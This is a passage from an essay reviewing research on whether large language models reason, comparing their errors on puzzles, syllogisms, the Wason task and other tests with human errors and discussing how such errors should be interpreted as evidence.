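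In River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind Claude had failed with. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where there are few ways to succeed. Claude's failure on an 11-move puzzle is still the closest result to a failure on a core case. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing examples are less common online, which would suggest that Claude relied on familiar solutions. Gemini's success shows that not all reasoning models had the problem.

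### Small errors in long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Execution can fail on a long task even if each step is easy. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, will complete 31 steps without error 73% of the time, but 255 steps only 8% of the time.

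To isolate execution, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named the words to look up, and asked for a running total. In one test without reasoning traces, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, went from almost perfect accuracy on the first turn to below 50% within 15 turns. Models without traces also made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, while reasoning models did not. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

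Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models an explicit rule for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and asked for the first *c* moves. Accuracy collapsed as *c* grew, but not in the way that independent errors would predict. They suggest that small errors in attention add up over a long text until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on a noise rate *r* and on the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it simplifies to

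$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If *r* is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A model can therefore seem to reach a sudden limit without any change in how it works.

The formula fitted the Tower of Hanoi results well, and Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated random errors cause the collapse, not a failure of reasoning. But they always used ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. Errors that depended only on the number of moves would not produce that difference.

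On Checker Jumping, errors look more like a pupil's systematic mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few hard ones they repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. OpenAI's o4-mini often left out one red checker when copying a long row, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Taking a vote among many answers didn't help on these steps, because the wrong answer was usually the most common.

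The models could get past a hard step when they approached it differently. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when it started at that step and every time when it started two steps earlier. With a method that combined predictions from overlapping runs, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of attempts.

On the Tower of Hanoi, errors are rarer and less concentrated, so voting works much better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the puzzle into single moves and has several model calls vote on each. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. More capable models have appeared since these studies, so the original collapse points are a poor guide to what LLMs can do now.

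These results also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help in the Apple study. If a model already has the right procedure but loses track of the pieces, giving it the procedure does not fix the error. A deflationist can reply that keeping track of the pieces is part of reasoning through a puzzle, and Sinha and colleagues themselves define a reasoning task as one that requires both planning and execution. That is a fair reason to deny that the models could reliably reason through long puzzles on their own, but not to treat their correct moves as luck.

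The errors that looked most disorderly in these studies came from a simpler task, adding two numbers of equal length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed erratically as the numbers grew, and Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely. They suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they gave it a digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition", its accuracy followed the predicted curve. If their suspicion is right, errors that look random can come from several orderly procedures, and testing each procedure separately may reveal the pattern.

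## Errors that people also make

People who hear that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. They can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and it is one of many mistakes people make regularly. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, nobody concludes from it that people can't judge such probabilities. The usual explanation is that people use a rule of thumb that fails in this kind of case.

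An inflationist can use mistakes like this to defend LLMs:

1. People make systematic errors in reasoning.
2. These errors do not show that people can't reason.
3. LLMs make similar errors.
4. Therefore these errors do not show that LLMs can't reason.

This parity argument depends only on the modest claim that someone who gets the Linda question wrong can still reason, not on whether people could turn out to be irrational in general.

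If we excuse a model's error because people also make it, we assume that the error means much the same in both, which isn't obvious. If a friend who has done our accounts for years gets a sum wrong, we don't start to doubt that they can add, but the same mistake from a stranger might leave us unsure. We have plenty of other evidence that people reason, and a deflationist thinks we have much less for LLMs. The comparison with people is therefore most convincing for errors that are very common among people who can reason.

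### Content effects

People solve logic problems better when the subject matter is familiar or the right answer is believable. These content effects are a hard test for the parity argument because, on both Shea's account and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, errors that depend on a problem's subject matter are the ones that count against reasoning.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues compared five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, with nearly a thousand people in the UK. They wrote three kinds of new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

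In the easiest problems, people and models had to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". They could choose "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true but doesn't follow, or "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows but is false. Both groups were highly accurate, and neither did significantly worse when the right answer was absurd.

The second kind were syllogisms, in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two premises. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. Many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays". Neither conclusion follows, because those readers might not be students. The people and all five models were more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity.

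The third was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. The models were generally more accurate than the people. Like people, they did better with realistic rules, such as one about passengers showing passports, than with arbitrary ones, though this difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

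Participants in this experiment had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, the people did not do significantly better than that. A wrong answer was therefore about as likely from a person trying to solve the problem as from someone picking at random, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Assuming people can reason, a wrong answer to this problem is almost no evidence that whoever gave it cannot reason.

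Lampinen and colleagues also measured how confident each model was by comparing the probabilities of its top two answers. On the sentence completions and syllogisms, models tended to be more confident on problems that people answered faster, even after the researchers controlled for content type and accuracy. They found no such link on the Wason task. The link on the other two tasks doesn't show that people and models use the same method, since a problem could be hard for each for different reasons.

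The errors also differed. On the Wason task, people more often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often chose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, like the F. But some models looked more human when the researchers scored their answers another way.

The puddle example partly answers the worry about general procedures. A model that went only by what is believable would say that seas are bigger than puddles whatever the premise, and these models mostly didn't. The inference is very simple, but the result suggests that a system can have a procedure that ignores content and still be swayed by content on harder problems. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews evidence that models also show content effects with other rules of logic, and looks for the cause inside the models.

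### Do better models make fewer human errors?

For a while, better models seemed to make more of the errors that people make. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, used a theory that people reason by raising questions and answering them as directly as they can. Suppose your hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack, and you learn that it contains an ace. Most people conclude that it contains a queen, but it might hold an ace, a king and a jack. According to the theory, they treat the first statement as a question about which pair they have, and the ace as the answer. The same procedure gives the right answer in modus ponens, so the theory explains good and bad inferences in the same way.

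Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave three OpenAI models 61 problems and asked what followed from each. GPT-3 produced a fallacy predicted by a theory of human reasoning on 18% of them, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%. When asked instead whether the predicted conclusion followed, the models endorsed a fallacy on 18%, 23% and 20%, with no significant change. GPT-4 was also right more often than GPT-3.5.

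In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on 383 new problems designed to produce these fallacies. Models that users ranked higher were no more accurate, but a larger share of their errors were the ones the theory predicted (a correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises, which helps people, removed half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68% of GPT-4.5's. One weakness is that the study called errors "human-like" if the theory predicted them, and did not compare the models with people who had tried the same problems.

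By 2025, the best models had almost stopped being swayed by belief when judging syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, were right at least 99% of the time. Their accuracy was less than two percentage points lower when logic and believability conflicted than when they agreed.

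Some of the other models had gaps of up to 47 points, but these are hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems on which logic and belief supposedly agreed were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 on which they conflicted. A model that labeled every syllogism invalid would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points, even if belief had no influence on it. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model with a gap of 28 points, did label more than half of the valid syllogisms invalid. The near-perfect models don't have this problem, because they were right about both valid and invalid syllogisms.

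The Wason task still produces a content effect in reasoning models. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki et al., 2026) compares arbitrary rules with rules about what someone must do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". GPT-OSS-120B solved all the problems about what someone must do but only 70% of the arbitrary ones, and Qwen3-32B solved 99% and 60%. Usually fewer than 10% of people solve the arbitrary version, so these models have the same weakness as people but to a much smaller degree.

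GPT-OSS-120B and people also make different mistakes. With arbitrary rules, the model nearly always chose both of the cards it needed, and most of its errors came from turning over an extra one, whereas people typically leave out a card they need. Similar drops in accuracy can therefore come from different mistakes, and a parity argument based only on scores doesn't account for this.

Writing out the steps doesn't by itself remove the bias toward believable answers. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to work through syllogisms step by step and ignore plausibility often wrote traces that seemed logical but still ended in the believable answer.

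### Moses, sleep and the surgeon

Grzankowski and colleagues propose three more parallels, which they offer as suggestive rather than decisive. The best supported is the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", though they know it was Noah's ark. Early and small LLMs often did the same.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tested models on 50 new questions with false assumptions, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. GPT-3 fell for 72% of them, ChatGPT for 16% and GPT-4 for 8%. Separate questions confirmed that GPT-3 had the knowledge it needed in every case, so, like people, it was failing to use something it knew. Telling it to check for untrue assumptions cut its error rate to 32%. Models older than GPT-3, such as GPT-2, mostly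 gave answers to these and similar trick questions that were neither correct nor tempting, so the human mistake became common only as models improved.

People are more likely to miss a wrong word if it is close in meaning to the right one. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in ChatGPT. They asked it, for example, in which comic strip Snoopy is the black and white cat, or the black and white mouse. Snoopy is a dog, and ChatGPT missed such errors more often when the wrong word was closer in meaning to the right one, as "cat" is to "dog". Vicuna, a smaller model, did not show this pattern.

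The Moses illusion has limited relevance to reasoning, however. It shows that people and models can overlook a false assumption, but answering "two" requires no inference. Some who give that answer may also have understood which story the question was about.

The second parallel is with false memories. After studying a list of words like "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake", many people remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. The usual explanation is that the related words activate it in memory. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to some LLM hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), those in which the false detail would fit. They argue that such errors suggest associative processing in both people and LLMs but don't rule out other kinds of reasoning in either.

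That conclusion seems right, but the comparison is loose. The person misremembers a list they have just studied, whereas a model that hallucinates is often wrong about something it never reliably learned. Putting the word list in a prompt wouldn't be a fair test either, because the model could look back at every word while it answered. The human error is also one of memory, so even an exact parallel would be better evidence of what models know than of how they reason.

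The third parallel is with an old riddle in which a father and son are in a car crash that kills the father. The surgeon about to operate on the son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. LLMs reliably gave this answer, but they also gave it in versions where the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man. Grzankowski and colleagues explain this error in broadly the same way as the Moses illusion, as a learned answer that comes too quickly.

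The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the two errors equally excusable. Who built the ark doesn't affect how many animals were on it. In the altered surgeon riddle, the changed detail determines the answer, because a woman who has just died can't be the surgeon. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less vulnerable to this mistake. Someone who has heard the riddle many times might blurt out "his mother" while half listening, and if experiments showed that people often did so, the parallel would be much stronger. Without such evidence, the surgeon error looks more like GPT-3.5's answers about the popcorn than like a human bias.

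### Anthropofabulation

One way to get these comparisons wrong is to overrate people. Cameron Buckner introduced the term "anthropofabulation" in a discussion of animal minds to describe the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, someone might deny that a chimpanzee understands what others can see, on the grounds that it relies on cues such as where their eyes are pointing, and forget that people rely on those cues too.

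Critics of LLMs can hold models to a standard that people don't meet either. Lampinen and colleagues mention some who doubted that models were "actually reasoning" because they did better with numbers that appear more often in their training data. These critics implicitly assumed that real reasoning ignores content entirely, but even academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on the arbitrary version of the Wason task. The remedy is to give people the same problems as the models before deciding what a failure means.

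Researchers can also set the human standard too low. Many of the participants who did badly on Lampinen and colleagues' Wason task answered quickly. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on the realistic rules, though still not on the arbitrary ones. People who think for longer may also be better at logic, but if time helps, the quick answers understate what people can do. Comparing those answers with ones a model gives after writing a long reasoning trace would give the model an unfair advantage.

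### Copying, correction and the rest of the profile

A deflationist may object that LLMs make human errors because they copied them from the human text they were trained on. If so, the resemblance is not evidence of how LLMs think, or whether they do.

Literal copying can't be the whole explanation, since the models made these errors on newly written problems. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people and models might both come to rely on believability because it usually helps. Most of what people reason about is familiar and believable, and so is most of the text that a model has to predict. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica go further, arguing that a model could learn fallacies from text in which most of the reasoning is correct, if the same procedure produces both good and bad inferences. Neither idea has much direct support yet. Testing them would mean training models on text with and without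 the human errors, and Lampinen and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment.

Even if a model picked up an error from people, that wouldn't show that it can't reason, because people pick up bad habits of reasoning from one another. But an inflationist can't treat human-like errors as evidence that a model reasons, because a system that merely imitated people would make them too. The fact that people make the same errors shows, at most, that these errors don't count against a model's ability to reason.

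Another objection is that people usually correct themselves when someone points out the mistake. Once you mention a hand with an ace, a king and a jack, most people will probably see why the queen doesn't follow. LLMs can sometimes do this too, as Claude did when de Haan and colleagues asked it "Why?" about the shoe box. More general advice has had mixed results. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica retested the models on problems where they had committed fallacies. Telling them to reason step by step removed 8 of GPT-4's 19 fallacies but only 4 of GPT-3.5's 17. Telling GPT-3.5 to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives removed 14 of the 17.

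None of those instructions said what the mistake was, so they offered less help than a person normally gets. If a model kept saying the surgeon was the boy's dead mother after someone explained the mistake, the comparison with hasty people would no longer excuse the error.

A model that matches people on one error may not match them on others, and this objection limits the argument most. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 showed several human effects but not anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. In Cai and colleagues' 12 experiments on language, ChatGPT matched the human pattern in 10 and Vicuna in seven. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that advanced models did better than people on many tests of rationality, but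 GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model still struggled with belief bias.

An inflationist can accept all this, because the argument is only about particular errors. They have to show for each error that people make it too, so the argument doesn't apply to a mistake like advising someone to walk to the car wash unless people also make that mistake.

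## Errors that people would not make

The parity argument offers no defence for mistakes that people don't make, and deflationists find these the most telling. But "a person wouldn't make that mistake" can mean three different things:

- People rarely fail the item at all. This is an unexpected failure.
- People often fail the item, but few of those who fail give the answer that the model gave. This is an unusual answer.
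- The model fails the item and passes harder ones, although people who fail the item nearly always fail the harder ones too. This is an unusual combination.

Miscounting four mugs is presumably an unexpected failure. People who get 7 × 8 wrong tend to give nearby entries in the times table, such as 48 or 63, so 11 would be an unusual answer. A combination of successes and failures can be unusual even if it includes no task that everyone finds easy. If half of all adults failed at long division and hardly any of that half could do calculus, a model that did calculus but kept failing at long division would be unlike them.

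All three definitions depend on which people the model is compared with and whether they worked under the same conditions as the model. For example, an error that no accountant would make may be common among ten-year-olds.

Claims about unexpected failures often rest on a guess about how people would perform. *BrainBench* (2026) reports three questions that all eight models failed on every run. The questions are meant to be trivial for people, but the study had no formal human baseline. Such guesses can be wrong, since *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem can cause both people and models to make mistakes. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence because it includes human results. In puzzles that asked for words meeting spelling constraints, people found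 words like "data" and "papa" more than 80% of the time, while models missed them more than 92% of the time.

### Measuring whether errors agree

Two test-takers with the same score may have failed entirely different questions. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

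Suppose a person and a model each get 80 questions out of 100 right. Even if their errors are unrelated, we should expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). To tell whether they make similar errors, we need to count how many of the model's 20 errors are on questions the person also got wrong.

| Questions both get wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
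|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answers the person and the model gave, so it can't detect unusual answers. It is also not very informative about very accurate models. If the person misses 20 questions and the model misses one, kappa can't exceed about 0.08, even if the person misses that question too.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that two systems with the same strategy must make errors on the same items. That holds only if the errors come from the strategy. Two accountants who add in the same way but make occasional random slips would get different sums wrong, and their error consistency (κ) would be close to zero.

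When Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks, κ between the two groups was close to zero in two of three experiments with altered pictures. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. In *LAION-C* (2025), κ between newer vision models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. These values are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the average κ between two people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so a strict enough threshold would classify some people's errors as non-human.

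*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares people with Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter at three levels of reasoning effort, on 400 ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links them, and applies it to a new grid. Across the puzzles, the models' success rates correlated only weakly with people's (0.30 to 0.34) and more strongly with each other's (0.49 to 0.82). Some of that stronger agreement is unsurprising, since three of the four sets of model results came from GPT-OSS-120B.

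The wrong answers from people and models were more alike. LeGris and colleagues started from a program for each correct rule and had an LLM look for small edits that would reproduce a given wrong answer. This worked for about half of the errors they examined, both human and machine. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the rest blue. People's most common wrong answer fits a rule that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Picking the wrong feature like this was the most common type of error for both people and models.

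LeGris and colleagues also trained statistical classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle. The classifiers could identify the errors of models less accurate than people, but were not reliably better than chance for models more accurate than people. So the more accurate models tended to fail different puzzles from people, but failed them in similar ways. This comparison covers only the half of errors that a small edit could reproduce, and the strangest errors may be in the other half.

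Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, found a similar resemblance on 3,202 multiple-choice exam questions. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so a random wrong answer would match a third of the time. The models were fairly small by current standards.

### Potemkin understanding

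A deflationist can argue that if a model makes errors people would not make, it isn't solving problems as people do. The model could still be reasoning in a different way, so a more careful deflationist would use the strange errors to cast doubt on the model's successes.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by explaining that we trust an exam with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will show this when asked to define a haiku, so we don't need to read every haiku they write.

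Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

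A person who answers all the keystone questions about a concept correctly has understood it. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human tests are valid for LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand concepts as people do. Their formal result supports a weaker claim, that the tests are valid *if* LLMs and people have the same misunderstandings. Suppose a model treated mentioning a fish as a requirement for every haiku. Probably no person makes this mistake, but asking the model to define a haiku would reveal it, so the human test would still work. A test fails only when a model has a misunderstanding that the test can't detect, and this has to be shown case by case.

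To look for such cases, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, and 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but produced words that didn't rhyme when asked to use it, and then recognised that they didn't.

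The paper reports the 28% error rate as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, because it doubles error rates on yes-or-no questions so that random guessing gives a rate of 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this inflates the numbers. It then halves all the rates, including those for producing and editing examples, though Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the rates for tasks where guessing is right half the time.

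The post's other objections are stronger. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they never measured how people do on these tasks. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. People seem likely to do better than the models on rhyme schemes, but less so on game theory.

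Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about memorised definitions. They also ran an analysis that required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and this improved its later results only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

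This points to a problem with the definition, which doesn't allow for occasional slips. Someone who knows exactly what a haiku is but once miscounts a syllable differs from $f^*$ on that poem, and so has potemkin understanding by this definition.

They also tested whether models contradicted themselves, by asking each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later asking it which it had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. In another test, models graded answers to questions they had written themselves, and these two reasoning models did much worse, disagreeing with the expected grade about 33% and 25% of the time. In one published example, which many people would also hesitate over, Claude correctly worked out that two people were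 third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to those of current models. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a cleaner example of a test for people that did not work on a machine. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers discovered that words like "not" hinted at the correct answers. When they removed these clues, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

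### Errors predicted from training

Strange errors are better evidence about a model's process when someone has predicted them from a theory of that process. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, derived such predictions from the training objective. Because a model trained to predict text learns which text is likely, they expected models to do better when the correct answer is likely text and when the task is common, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

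Tests of five models from that period, including GPT-4, supported this. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When it decoded messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs can't do the harder ones.

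A deflationist can fairly say that someone who was simply shifting letters would not be so sensitive to the content of the message. But GPT-4 still decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences exactly. That is hard to explain if it was only producing likely text, since it would then almost never have matched an unlikely sentence letter for letter. GPT-4 seems to have had a way of decoding that its tendency to produce likely text often overrode.

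A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Whether a task was common or rare mattered much less. For example, the model was almost perfect at forming acronyms both from the first letters of words, which is common, and from the second letters, which is rare. A difference reappeared on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

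These figures are out of date, since o1-preview is more than two years old. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles suggest that a task's rarity is no longer necessarily much of an obstacle. They don't show whether the likelihood of the answer still matters, because the experiment didn't vary that likelihood.

### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more extensively trained models had improved mainly on questions people expected to be hard, and still got some of the easiest ones wrong. The newer models were also more likely to give a wrong answer where older models had avoided answering.

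Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, made a similar comparison with models up to late 2025. They used 339 mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance exam, along with published figures for how many students missed each one. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right when it reasoned at length, so it missed about two questions.

Other models did fail easier questions. Among 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students had missed, Park and colleagues found 11 that Qwen3-VL-32B usually got right when it answered at once and usually got wrong when it reasoned first. They found four such questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-VL-32B got only 6.5% of all 339 questions right without reasoning, so 11 is a large loss relative to the number it could answer that way. With reasoning, it solved six of the 23 questions that at least 93% of students had missed.

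This combination looks unusual, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. They show the share of students who missed each question, but not whether the students who missed the easier ones also missed the hardest.

Newer models pass many test items that people fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. Models still generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved.

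Some unusual error patterns can be explained by a lack of knowledge. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers answered questions on the topics that models found hardest. Their scores fell gradually from the beginner questions to the expert ones, while the models stayed close to guessing at every level. A person who had never heard of a topic would also have to guess at every level, and we wouldn't doubt their reasoning.

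### A different process may still be reasoning

An inflationist can accept that LLMs work differently from people and still hold that they reason. Someone who adds on an abacus may misplace a bead worth five and get a total that is off by exactly five. People who add on paper seldom make that mistake, but both groups are adding. Both methods would pass Shea's test, since each works for any numbers.

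Some evidence suggests that good reasoning shares features across people and models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared written reasoning from both and found that the same elements predicted success, although people and models reasoned in very different ways. The paper suggests that these elements may reflect what any reasoner needs to solve the problems.

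The best-known error that looks absurd but has a good explanation comes from image recognition. Researchers can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat by changing the pixels so slightly that people see no difference. For years, these altered pictures, called adversarial images, seemed to show that classifiers had learned nothing real about dogs or cats.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to pictures so that a classifier would mislabel them, for example by taking a dog for a cat. They then relabeled each picture to match the mistake, so the labels looked wrong to people. But a new classifier trained on these pictures and labels did far better than chance on ordinary, unaltered photographs. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that correlate with cats in ordinary photographs.

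Optical illusions suggest how our own errors might look from outside. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. One common explanation is that the visual system uses cues that are normally a good guide to size and distance. The mistake would seem bizarre when compared with the output of a machine that simply measured the lines, but it doesn't show that people can't see.

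The comparison has limits. People can measure the lines and stop believing what they see, whereas a classifier that only outputs a label has no other way to check. Both cases also involve perception rather than reasoning. More importantly, a model can use a real pattern without having a general procedure. Distance is usually a good guide to whether to walk or drive, but models that relied on it advised walking to the car wash.

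LLMs can rely on such patterns even when their answers are right. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules models gave for grid puzzles. On puzzles that depended on which objects were above others in three dimensions, few rules mentioned this arrangement, and many used shallower features such as density. An inflationist can call this an unfamiliar kind of reasoning only if the rules also work on new puzzles of the same type.

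### What strange errors are evidence of

The best-supported conclusion is that tests made for people can mislead when given to models. This matters because we are used to inferring one ability from another. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for the board and the movable pieces, but often filled the application with invalid positions. Mineault and colleagues write that a novice programmer might struggle with the code but would at least check that the application did its job.

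It is harder to infer from strange errors that models use a different process. The disagreement between people and models comes partly from random slips and partly from differences in what they know or how they receive the question. The correlation in the ARC study is too weak to dismiss the difference, but it doesn't show what the process is. LLMs also don't all fail alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on questions with similar traps, and the five pairs of models whose failures overlapped least all included Claude Opus 4.7.

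An error's strangeness alone is weak evidence that a model does not reason at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect even very capable systems to fail some obvious tasks. Such failures are hard to interpret because their weight as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the failure is if the model reasons with how probable it is if the model doesn't. Suppose a person who can reason would fail a certain easy question with probability 0.02, and a system that can't reason would fail it with probability 0.6. If a model that reasons would also fail with probability 0.02, a failure would lower the probability that the model reasons from 0.5 to about 0.03. But if a model reasoned in a way that made this question hard, it might fail with probability 0.4, and a failure would then lower the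 probability that it reasons only from 0.5 to 0.4.

If models differ so much from people that we learn little when they pass a human test, then deflationists must also accept that human failure rates are a poor guide to what a model's failures mean. To show that a strange error counts against reasoning, they need a rival explanation that predicts the error, as the remembered story did for GPT-3.5's answers about the popcorn.

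## What the model's internal workings and written steps show

A rival explanation can predict exactly the same answers as the hypothesis that a model reasons. Researchers have trained one small transformer to read short computer programs and work out the value of a variable, and another to read the moves of an Othello game and name a legal next move. Both are right more than 99.9% of the time, so their scores alone can't show how each one works. The first seems to have learned a general procedure, while the second seems to rely on many narrow rules, each covering a small part of the board.

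Mixed error profiles raise the same problem. A model that solves most problems of some kind might have a general procedure that is occasionally blocked, or many narrow rules with gaps between them. Further test items can help, but we rarely know in advance where the blockages or gaps are, so the results usually fit either hypothesis. The predictions differ more clearly when someone changes the model's internals. If the model has a general procedure, removing whatever blocks it should let the model solve problems it had failed. If it has many narrow rules, disabling one should cause failures only on the few problems that rule covers.

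### Changing a model's internal states

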